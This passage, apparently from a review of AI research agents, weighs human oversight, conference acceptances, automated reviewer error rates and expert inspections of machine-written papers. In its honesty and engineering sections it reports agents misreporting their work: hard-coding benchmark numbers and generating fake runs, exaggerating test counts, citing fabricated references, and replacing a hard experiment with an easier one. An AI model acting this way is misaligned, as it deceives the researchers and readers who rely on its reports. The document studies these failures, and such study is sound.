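where p is the chance of a serious mistake at that point, q is the chance that the person notices it, L is the time lost if nobody does, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose the student can read the code that selects her test photographs in 15 minutes. If there is a 10% chance of a mix-up, she would notice it 80% of the time, and redoing the study would take 20 hours, then the check saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 hours on average. Approving the colors of her plots wouldn't come close to paying for itself.

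The choice of question and design usually passes this test, because a mistake there can waste everything that follows. The main problems in Fujimura's papers came from that choice. In 19 of 20 outside reviews, the AI reviewers judged the main answer partly predictable from the design. A person who spent ten minutes asking what each possible result would teach anyone might have rejected some of those questions before the agent spent up to 12 hours on them. Interpretation is also worth checking, since the reviewer of the first drafts mostly criticized the agent's conclusions rather than how it ran the experiments.

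In their survey of work through June 2026, Kong and colleagues conclude that collaboration under human control is more reliable than full autonomy, partly because automation can hide failures without removing them. This is a reason to keep people involved, but designers still have to decide at which stages.

Some serious mistakes happen in steps that look routine. A person who reviewed only the question and the conclusions of The AI Scientist's workshop paper would have missed the overlap between its training and test data. Approval can also become a formality if the person can't easily see what the agents have done. Some of Agent Laboratory's users asked for better ways to inspect intermediate results.

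Other models can do part of this checking. Fujimura's critic improved the designs, and an AI reviewer with access to the records found the unsupported claim in the wetland study. It therefore makes sense for models to check the routine steps of every run and for people to focus on the question, the design and the interpretation. This recommendation is a judgment, because none of these studies compared the same amount of human attention at different points in a run.

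A person should still decide whether to submit a paper, even if agents become good at everything else. Waiting a day for approval does little harm, but a bad submission wastes time that reviewers and readers didn't agree to spend.

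## What acceptance and review scores show

A few developers have submitted machine-written papers to conferences and workshops to see whether reviewers would accept them. Others use automated reviewers, which can score hundreds of papers cheaply. How much a good result means depends on how many papers the developer submitted and how often that kind of reviewer is wrong.

### The ICLR workshop test

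Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to one venue, the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organizers and a university ethics board had agreed to the experiment. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some were machine-written but not which ones, and they could decline to review any paper that might be machine-written.

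The paper on compositional regularization scored 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said that in all likelihood they would have accepted it. Yamada and colleagues withdrew it as planned, because they didn't want to set a precedent before researchers had settled on rules for AI-generated papers. Their other two submissions, about noisy labels and about detecting crop pests, did not meet the acceptance threshold.

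The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32% that year. If each of the three papers had had a 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would have been 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. At least one acceptance is therefore expected from three ordinary workshop papers, and a single acceptance is also compatible with three somewhat worse ones. One success in three is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Even that range doesn't describe the system's typical output, because people picked the three papers from a larger pool.

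The developers also reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop but none was good enough for the main conference.

### Zochi at ACL 2025

A few months later, ACL, the leading conference on language technology, accepted a machine-written paper for its main proceedings. The company Intology's agent, Zochi, wrote the paper about a way to make chatbots break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. ACL (2025) accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main conference, or about 20%, so this was a much harder test than the workshop.

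According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, the company's announcement, the paper's final meta-review score was 4, which put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. Intology calls Zochi the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a conference of this rank. The same announcement describes what people did:

- They gave Zochi its research area, "novel jailbreaking methods".
- They made the figures, formatted the citations and fixed minor errors in the writing.
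- They reviewed the paper internally several times and checked all the results and code before submitting it.
- They answered the reviewers and wrote the rebuttal without Zochi.

Zochi chose the specific question, designed and ran the experiments, and wrote most of the text, so the main claim about its abilities holds up reasonably well. But "independently" is too strong, because humans handled the rebuttal, which can change reviewers' scores, and checked the code, which is the step most likely to catch a fatal mistake.

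The ACL paper's history also complicates the claim. An earlier version had appeared at an ICLR workshop, so outside reviewers had already seen the work. Yamada and colleagues point out that Zochi's workshop papers involved substantial human intervention, including steering the experiments. Intology's statement that people supplied only the research area applies to the newer version of the system. Some of the ACL paper's core idea may date from when people were steering the experiments.

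### Other acceptances

Another company, Autoscience, submitted papers by its agent Carl to ICLR 2025 workshops. Yamada and colleagues report that people wrote the related-work sections and edited several other sections, and that the papers went to a track for very short papers, which had a lower standard. R&D World reports that an improved version of Carl later produced a full-length paper, which an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted.

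*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that automated parts of a project to extend a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The project submitted one paper, which ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted for a talk in its main program. The researchers had verified the work thoroughly and edited the manuscript. They are the paper's authors and describe the system as a tool they used. The acceptance is therefore good evidence that such a system can contribute to publishable research, but little evidence of what the system produces alone.

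Kong and colleagues conclude that, as of June 2026, end-to-end systems had not consistently met the acceptance standards of major venues. Newer systems add little evidence because their developers mostly haven't tested them against those standards. Nam and colleagues used automated reviewers and recruited people, rather than conference reviewers, to score ScientistTwo's papers. The workshop-level ratings of Fujimura's papers came from AI reviewers that nobody had calibrated against human decisions.

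Some venues now invite machine-written papers. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) describes an online conference with AI systems as both the primary authors and the reviewers. A NeurIPS (2026) workshop has a track for AI-led papers and a public trial of AI review. An acceptance at such a venue can't be compared directly with one at ICLR or ACL, because the competing papers and the reviewers are different.

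### How much two committees disagree

Even an acceptance at a leading conference depends partly on luck. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. In 2021, the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the two experiments.

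| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The disagreement rates expected by chance come from 2a(1 − a), where a is the acceptance rate. With a = 0.227, as in 2021, two committees choosing at random would disagree on 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed on fewer papers, but not by a huge margin.

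The disagreement rate is only 23% mainly because both committees reject most submissions. The other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, which is the more relevant figure for a developer who announces an acceptance.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Disagreement falls to 16.0% if a decision that an area chair had marked as easy to change counts as agreement with the other committee. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts.

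High rankings were even less stable. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This is a reason to be cautious about Zochi's place in the top 8.2%, although ACL runs its reviews differently and nobody has measured how stable that score is.

*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in ICLR's reviews from 2017 to 2025 without having a second committee review the same papers. Its simulation with three reviewers per paper reproduces the disagreement between committees that NeurIPS found in 2021.

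Careless reviewing probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In 2021, NeurIPS also asked authors to rank their own submissions, and coauthors disagreed on which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. Reviewers who didn't work on the papers and spend only a few hours on them can't be expected to settle the question.

### One acceptance out of how many

Noise matters more when a developer can submit many papers. If each of a system's papers has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 is accepted is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This is the same as the chance of at least one false alarm when testing twenty useless training tricks at the 5% significance level. A 5% chance is plausible for weak work, since papers rejected by one NeurIPS committee in 2021 had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other. That average includes many borderline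 papers, so the worst ones would do less well. A template-free paper by The AI Scientist costs roughly $25, so twenty would cost about $500. Most of the burden would fall on reviewers, who would have to write 60 reviews at three per paper.

An acceptance is weaker evidence of a system's quality when the developer has submitted many papers. For example, a poor system might have a 5% chance of acceptance per paper and a good one a 50% chance. If the developer submits one paper and the conference accepts it, that outcome is ten times as likely with the good system as with the poor one. If the developer submits twenty and announces that at least one was accepted, that outcome is almost certain with the good system and has a 64% chance with the poor one, so it is only about 1.6 times as likely with the good system.

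The calculation assumes that the papers succeed or fail independently. If papers from one system share a weakness, a reviewer who notices it in one would probably notice it in all of them, and twenty submissions would help less. But a developer can send a rejected paper to the next conference and get new reviewers.

Sakana AI's team disclosed that it had submitted three papers and Intology that it had submitted one, which makes their results much easier to interpret. Other developers don't have to disclose this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Submission counts also don't show how developers chose which papers to submit. Intology submitted its paper because it considered the contribution valuable enough, so people still decided which output the reviewers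 would see.

### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

With an automated reviewer, a developer can score every paper a system writes, so selection is less of a problem. The Automated Reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. It works like this:

1. A program extracts the text from the paper's PDF.
2. The model gets the text with NeurIPS's reviewer guidelines and writes a review. This includes strengths, weaknesses, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a recommendation.
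3. The model does this five times with the same prompt. The reviews differ because its output is partly random.
4. The same model, now in the role of area chair, combines the five reviews into a meta-review and decides whether to accept the paper.

The reviewer doesn't search the literature or see any code or logs. Yamada and colleagues restricted it to the manuscript so they could compare it fairly with human reviewers, who normally work that way.

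They tested it on ICLR papers with known decisions. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions could have been in the model's training data. Another set had papers from 2025, after that data ended. For a human comparison, they used the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, treating one committee's decisions as correct and measuring how well the other committee's decisions matched them.

| | Automated Reviewer (2025 ICLR papers) | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) |
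|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| False positive rate (rejected papers it accepts) | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| False negative rate (accepted papers it rejects) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer rejects. The Automated Reviewer matches the human committee on this measure, and Sakana AI concludes from such figures that it "matches human performance". But their rates of false acceptance and false rejection are almost exactly reversed. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, while the human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted.

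Sakana AI also emphasizes the higher F1 score, which combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right with the share of accepted papers it finds. Most of that advantage comes from the mix of test papers. About 44% of the 2025 ICLR set were accepted papers, compared with 27% in the NeurIPS comparison, and F1 rises with the share of accepted papers. A reviewer that accepted everything would score 0.61 on the ICLR set. With the NeurIPS mix and the same error rates, the Automated Reviewer's F1 would be about 0.51, close to the human score of 0.49. Yamada and colleagues warn that the two sets of papers differ and that this could explain the gap.

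The reviewer's leniency also depends heavily on its prompt's wording. In a smaller test, apparently on the older papers, the basic prompt gave a false positive rate of 0.45 and a false negative rate of 0.15. Adding an instruction to reject when uncertain changed these to 0.18 and 0.41, while adding one to accept when uncertain changed them to 0.88 and zero. The reviewer's accept-or-reject decisions therefore mean little unless the developer also reports the prompt and its error rates. For example, the Automated Reviewer rejected all three workshop papers with its usual conference prompt, but after the developers adjusted the prompt for workshops, it accepted the one that the human reviewers had liked.

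Comparisons between systems are safer because the same prompt applies to both. Yamada and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher when it ran on newer models and when it had a larger budget for experiments. Each point in the model comparison represents only three or six papers, but the trend from 2023 to 2025 is clear. Still, a newer model might score higher by doing better research or by describing the same research better, and a reviewer that reads only the text can't easily tell which.

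An automated reviewer validated on human papers may not be reliable on machine-written ones. People who write clearly about their experiments have usually run them, so the text of a human paper is some guide to the work behind it. CycleResearcher's papers, however, got good simulated review scores even though they contained invented results. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a different system, can't be trusted on its own.

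### When few papers deserve acceptance

A false positive rate of 0.52 does the most damage when most of the papers are bad. Suppose that a system writes 1,000 papers and 10% of them deserve acceptance. If p is the share that deserve it, then among the papers a reviewer accepts, the share that deserve it is

p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

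| Out of 1,000 papers, 100 of them deserving | Automated Reviewer's rates | Human committee's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving papers accepted | 83 | 48 |
| Undeserving papers accepted | 468 | 153 |
| All papers accepted | 551 | 201 |
| Share of accepted papers that are deserving | 15% | 24% |

An acceptance from the Automated Reviewer would raise the chance that a paper is good from 10% to only 15%. An acceptance from the human committee would raise it to 24%, so about three in four accepted papers would still be bad. If the Automated Reviewer were instructed to reject when uncertain, its acceptance would raise the chance to about 27%, assuming the rates from the smaller test held up.

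These percentages are rough. Yamada and colleagues measured errors against conference decisions, which are a noisy guide to whether a paper deserved acceptance. A real committee might also find very bad papers easier to reject than the typical NeurIPS submission. The percentages are probably the right order of magnitude, but they would fall to about 3% and 5% for a system with only 2% of papers deserving acceptance.

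The Automated Reviewer would be more useful for screening out papers before people review them. In the example, it rejects 449 papers, of which only 17 are good. If people reviewed only the rest, they would save almost half their time but miss about one good paper in six.

### Whether blind review is a fair test

The best argument for submitting machine-written papers to blind review is that human-written papers are judged the same way. Yamada and colleagues call it a kind of Turing test for AI scientists and perhaps the fairest measure of their work. Reviewers who don't know which papers are machine-written can't penalize or favor them for it. Unlike the system's developers, reviewers also have no stake in it. Developers can't choose a standard that suits their system, as they can when they build their own reviewer or write their own scoring rules.

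Kirgis and colleagues object that peer review was a weak measure of research quality even before machine-written papers arrived. Conferences have grown so fast that many reviewers aren't experts on the papers they get. Experts may have only a few hours for each paper and aren't expected to check every technical detail. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers to examine the core arguments. Under these conditions, a reviewer can easily notice a missing comparison but will rarely open the code.

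In the workshop test, for example, the reviewers asked for a clearer reason why the penalty should help, for tests on other kinds of network such as Transformers, and for more tasks and datasets. These were sensible requests that a careful reader of the manuscript could make. The reviewers also credited the paper with clearly demonstrating that the penalty didn't bring the expected improvement. But the experiment couldn't demonstrate this, because its training and test data overlapped, as Yamada and colleagues later found in the code.

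The same review scores are weaker evidence that a finding is true when a system worked unattended than when a person did the research. Reviewers can skip the code partly because they assume that an author has spent weeks with it, has discussed the results with colleagues, and would be embarrassed by a serious error. Such an author makes some mistakes less likely, but an unattended system's paper may not have one. A defender of blind review can reply that human papers also contain hidden mistakes, and that reviewers miss those just as often. That reply is fair if the question is whether a system's manuscripts meet the same standard as human ones, but less convincing if the question is whether the findings are true.

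Intology's staff had checked all the results and code for Zochi's paper, which is a good reason to have more confidence in it. But because of that check, ACL's decision can't show how Zochi would have done without the staff.

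## What experts found when they checked the research itself

Unlike Intology's staff, other researchers have left agents' work largely uncorrected, then compared the papers with the code and logs or asked specialists in the same question to grade them. They found engineering, honesty and judgment faults. An engineering fault stops an experiment from running or finishing. An honesty fault is anything in the paper that the run didn't produce, whatever the cause. With a judgment fault, the study runs and the paper may describe it accurately, but it can't answer its question or wasn't worth doing. Engineering faults seem to have become much rarer with newer models, while judgment faults have changed less.

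### The same papers scored with and without the files

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested how well ordinary coding agents do research with very little scaffolding. Their setup, ResearchArena, gave each agent a topic and short guidelines for finding an idea, running experiments and writing the paper. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5. Each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, such as compilers, privacy and computer vision, 117 in total.

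Each paper went through three assessments:

1. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which uses ICLR's scale from 0 to 10, scored the manuscript alone.
2. All three agents reviewed the paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results.
3. Two of the researchers inspected the paper and its files, with the earlier reviews at hand. They concentrated on whether numbers matched the files and whether references were real, since these questions have definite answers.

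For comparison, the Stanford reviewer also scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected.

| Papers | Stanford reviewer, manuscript only | Three agents with the files |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | Not scored |
| ICLR 2025, average submission | 5.42 | Not scored |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | Not scored |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
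| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |

Based on the manuscript alone, the Stanford reviewer gave Claude Code 5.45, about the same as the average human submission's 5.42. This similarity means little, because the reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected papers differ by only 0.25 points, while scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.75. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ICLR's own reviewers gave accepted papers an average of 6.54 and rejected papers 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points, though the comparison is a little unfair to the Stanford reviewer because the human scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

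The Stanford reviewer also rated the agents' papers more harshly in its written reviews than in its scores. Zhang and colleagues read every review and recorded whether it favored acceptance. The reviews favored accepting 76% of the accepted human papers, 52% of the rejected human papers, 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

Scores fell for all three agents when the reviewers had the files, but stricter reviewers may explain some of the drop. Codex gave papers an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave them 5.7, so a different panel could have shifted scores by more than the drop. The panel also scored no human papers. The papers from FARS offer some independent support for the finding that scores fall when reviewers have the files. The Stanford reviewer gave them an average of 5.06, while human volunteers who had the code and logs gave them 3.23.

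The two kinds of review differed widely on one Kimi Code paper, which was about training models with privacy protection and then compressing them. The Stanford reviewer gave it 5.3, about average for a rejected ICLR paper, but all three reviewers who had the files gave it 0. These three reviewers gave the best of the 117 papers an average of 6, where 8 meant acceptance. After their own inspection, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers met the standard of a leading conference.

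### Engineering: from crashes to working code

Early research agents often failed before producing results that experts could check. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template-based version of The AI Scientist on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They gave it working code for a film-recommendation algorithm, two example ideas and the goal of saving energy. The system added ten ideas and labeled all twelve novel, including well-known techniques and the two examples. Five of the twelve never produced a working experiment, often because the coding assistant cycled through faulty versions of the same script.

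Experiments that ran could still be wrong. One was meant to compare four values of a parameter but used the value 2 throughout, and the system never reran the baseline. The seven finished papers cost about $6 each. Each also took three and a half hours of human work, mostly to prepare the template.

With 2025 models, more experiments ran, but the agents sometimes replaced a hard experiment with an easier one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts in which Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code and text. Three failed. One was supposed to train a simulator of an uncertain environment together with a planner that searches ahead through possible actions. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of its steps. The coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the search, which was the main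 idea, with a standard method. In another project, the agent kept going back to an outdated software library it had been told not to use, even when an error had a different cause.

The fourth attempt produced a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks fails. Agents4Science, the conference for AI authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions, and it passed the organizers' code audit. But this one-in-four success rate doesn't show how the system would perform unattended, because people ended most of the failed experiments and edited the successful paper with Claude Code over two rounds, partly to tone down its claims.

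Kirgis and colleagues found far fewer engineering problems in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8. They gave it six days to work on each of two questions from unpublished papers. It searched the literature, repaired rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The team had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold that ran the agent. Before the test, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

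More powerful hardware doesn't seem to help these agents much. Zhang and colleagues used much faster H100 processors to rerun Codex on the eight topics that require a GPU, and its average score from the reviewers who had the files went from 4.50 to 4.26. They tested only Codex, which planned the smallest studies of the three agents, so faster hardware might still help an agent with more ambitious plans.

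### Honesty: results that the files don't support

The ResearchArena inspection gives the best available figures on honesty, and the agents differed enormously.

| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that don't match their files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
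| Papers that depart from their plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Average time per paper | 6.8 hours | 13.0 hours | 4.1 hours |

The top two rows include careless errors as well as fabrications. A paper fails to match its files if a number differs from the saved results, the code lacks a component the text describes, or a setting is different. The count of fabricated references includes real papers cited with the wrong authors or other wrong details.

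Some results were invented. For a paper on adapting image models to new data, Kimi Code wrote the benchmark scores into the script as constants and then generated individual "runs" by drawing random numbers around them. Claude Code more often exaggerated. Its paper on compiler optimization claimed tests on 87 programs, but the files supported only 20. The three automated reviewers with access to the files gave that paper 5.3 on average, above Claude Code's usual 4.6, even though their guidelines called for automatic rejection over such a mismatch. Automated reviewers can evidently overlook evidence they have access to or give it too little weight.

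Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them, which suggests that agents invent results partly to fill in for planned experiments they didn't run. The three agents differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm it.

The earlier studies found similar faults. In Beel and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Trehan and Chopra found that their system reported success after clear failures, and that drafts described modest work as the "first ever". They traced part of the problem to the evaluating agent, which relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs. Developers can fix that fairly easily by making the evaluator start from the logs.

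Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code of the Opus 4.8 runs and found no results that the agent had hidden or misrepresented in its two final papers. Agents working on subtasks had invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. This is encouraging, but two papers are too few to establish a rate. An agent that misreported results in 31% of its papers would still write two without misreporting any results about 48% of the time.

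### Judgment: experiments too small for their claims

Codex had the cleanest record in ResearchArena, yet 41% of its papers relied on underpowered experiments. Zhang and colleagues called a study underpowered if, for example, it used one small dataset where readers would expect several, or one random seed for a result that varies by chance. The calibration study would be underpowered if the student trained only one network each way on one small dataset, even if the student reported this accurately. Codex often called its papers "pilot" or "feasibility" studies, which is honest but leaves them with little to contribute.

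Both kinds of automated review credited papers for candid negative results, which Zhang and colleagues think human reviewers wouldn't count as a strength. An agent trained on such reviews might therefore learn to run small studies and candidly report that they failed.

All three agents also tended to test their methods against old baselines, even when their papers' related-work sections mentioned newer ones. One Claude Code paper on data cleaning presented a method that closely resembled an existing one, ShapleyPipe, but the paper didn't cite ShapleyPipe or compare the two methods.

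Trehan and Chopra report even more basic design errors. Their system was ready to test a hypothesis against a baseline that performed 95% below its published level, which would have made the comparison meaningless. In the simulator project, the agent tested its simplified method on a toy game so easy that both the new method and the baseline avoided every disaster. The system's evaluator flagged this only after the experiment had run.

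### Ideas before and after someone tried them

Poor judgment can be hard to detect in a proposal. In a 2024 experiment, specialists rated research ideas from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than ideas from human experts, which at first seemed to be an advantage for the model. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones.

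Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a randomly selected idea on one of them, without knowing its source. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work. Other specialists reviewed the resulting short papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Model's ideas, proposal | Model's ideas, carried out | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out |
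|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The model's advantage disappeared, but it may not have turned into a disadvantage, because the final differences between the two groups weren't statistically significant when each idea counted once. The evidence is stronger that scores for the model's ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures.

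The main reason seems to be that people who read a proposal tend to assume the method will work. One reviewer thought an idea from the model would deserve publication "if the experiments show significant improvements". The model also proposed studies that were too expensive. Six of its ideas called for people to judge the output, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusion. Two limits of the study are that all the ideas were about prompting language models and that the researchers spent somewhat less time on the model's ideas (94 hours, compared with 113).

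This matters for any research agent that, like The AI Scientist, picks its project by rating written ideas. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding that the ideas a language model rates as more novel are less likely to match later research. The paper's own idea generator beat general-purpose models on quality in blind comparisons, but the judges were automated and read only the proposals. The findings of Si and colleagues are a good reason to wait for experiments before concluding that its ideas are better.

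### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call their method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as a human team without seeing the team's paper. The two human-written papers were NeurIPS 2026 submissions that weren't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers for the new data.

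For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus money for GPUs. Members of the original teams then graded the results on a conference scale from 1 to 6. The personality paper got a 2 ("Reject") and the alarm paper got a 1 ("Strong Reject").

Both teams found the agent's initial ideas similar to their own early approaches. The problem was that the agent tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned them quickly. On the alarm question, it ruled out six approaches in the first fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that nothing inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. But he objected to inferring a general impossibility from a few failed attempts, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy.

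Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes:

- The agent misjudged the standard for publishable research and treated weak negative results as substantial findings.
- It responded uncreatively to problems with its design, usually by adding caveats or making a narrower claim.
- It reran individual experiments but never went back and started the project again with a new approach.
- It managed its resources poorly. In the personality project, it planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both runs left more than half of the model credits unspent.
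- It drifted from its instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The main agent had useful criticism from a second agent, which saw only the finished PDF. This reviewer found many of the same faults as the human graders and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. However, it listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the main agent gave all of them similar weight. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer was the most lenient of the tools and recommended accepting early drafts. The main agent cited that verdict in its final reports on both projects.

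### How much two rejections can show

The grading had clear potential for bias. The graders were coauthors of the evaluation and knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. One commented, in an aside he wouldn't have put in a formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Some of the evaluation's leaders also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The evaluation had no human comparison, such as another team given six days to answer the same question, so it can't show how much the short deadline or strict grading lowered the grades.

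Several faults don't depend on the graders' taste, though. Anyone can check the page count, and the alarm paper's general conclusion didn't follow from its experiments. Kirgis and colleagues also published the reviews so that other specialists can dispute them.

The sample of two is a more serious limit. If the agent succeeded on half of such questions, it would still fail on two in a row a quarter of the time. The OpenClaw bug may also have hurt its performance, because it wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one run and 5 in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the two papers failed in similar ways.

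To test whether the scaffold was to blame, they repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The new agent studied a naturally occurring change in real data, which the first agent had used only in a few final experiments. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. This time the agent spent too fast, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The repeat covers only one question, and the original team graded only the Opus 4.8 papers.

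All the models in these tests were released before August 2026, so the results may understate what agents can now do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fujimura's runs with GPT-6.1 Sol are more recent, and their main faults were also in judgment.

ScientistTwo, which also used Opus 4.8, got much better ratings from human reviewers. But the papers it started from gave it a baseline and a score to beat, while the agent in the shadow evaluations had to choose its own tests and comparisons.

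## Whether machine-written papers show that AI can speed up AI research

A good research agent for machine learning could help build better AI models, including its own successors. Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts of explosive AI progress expect AI systems to do AI research soon, and that the leading companies openly plan for this. Machine-written papers look like early evidence that it is happening. Yamada and colleagues, for example, think the rising scores of The AI Scientist's papers strongly imply that future versions will be much more capable. An argument from such papers to faster progress in AI needs three premises:

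1. Review scores of generated papers measure research ability.
2. Those scores will keep rising with better models and more computation.
3. The ability to complete papers is what limits progress in AI.

### What the scores measure

Review scores do contain some information about research ability. The Automated Reviewer agrees with conference decisions more often than chance. Kimi Code, which fabricated the most in ResearchArena, also got the lowest scores from a reviewer that read only the manuscripts. But the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, and human scores are noisy too. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the NeurIPS experiments with two committees found that half of the variation in review scores was subjective.

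Averaging scores over many papers reduces noise, but it doesn't help assess the parts of research that a manuscript barely shows. Kirgis and colleagues mention choosing which hypotheses to test, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed. The agent in their shadow evaluations did all the engineering but fell short on these. A score is therefore better evidence of a manuscript's quality than of how well its author would handle the next open question.

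### Rising scores and the judge behind them

Yamada and colleagues ran The AI Scientist on a range of language models and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Scores rose with the model's release date (p < 0.00001). The Automated Reviewer rated the average paper from the newer models close to borderline for a workshop. Scores also rose with the number of nodes (attempted experiments) in the search tree.

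The statistical test makes luck an unlikely explanation, but a judge that reads only the manuscript can't easily tell better research from better writing. PaperOrchestra's revision step, for example, raised simulated acceptance rates without changing the experiments.

A judge that is simply too lenient would raise all the scores by a similar amount and leave the trend intact. An error that grows as models improve is more serious, and favoring persuasive writing could be such an error.

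The gap between two models can also depend on the judge. In ResearchArena, Claude Code's papers beat Codex's by 0.52 points when the Stanford reviewer read the manuscripts, but by only 0.09 when the reviewers had the code and logs. The two panels differed in other ways, so access to the code and logs may not explain the whole difference. Still, a trend could be much flatter if it were measured by reviewers who had them.

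The effect of extra nodes is ambiguous for a similar reason. More attempts let the system make real progress by repairing broken scripts and running more comparisons, but they also give it more chances to find a result that looks good by luck. A judge that sees only the manuscript would probably reward both.

The scores will probably keep rising because the underlying models are improving quickly. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But Yamada and colleagues validated their judge on accept-or-reject decisions about ordinary conference papers, so nobody knows whether it would detect an important discovery. They also say it isn't clear how far AI can produce ideas that resemble great conceptual leaps. Rising scores can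 therefore support a forecast of more acceptable-looking papers, but not much more.

### What limits progress in AI

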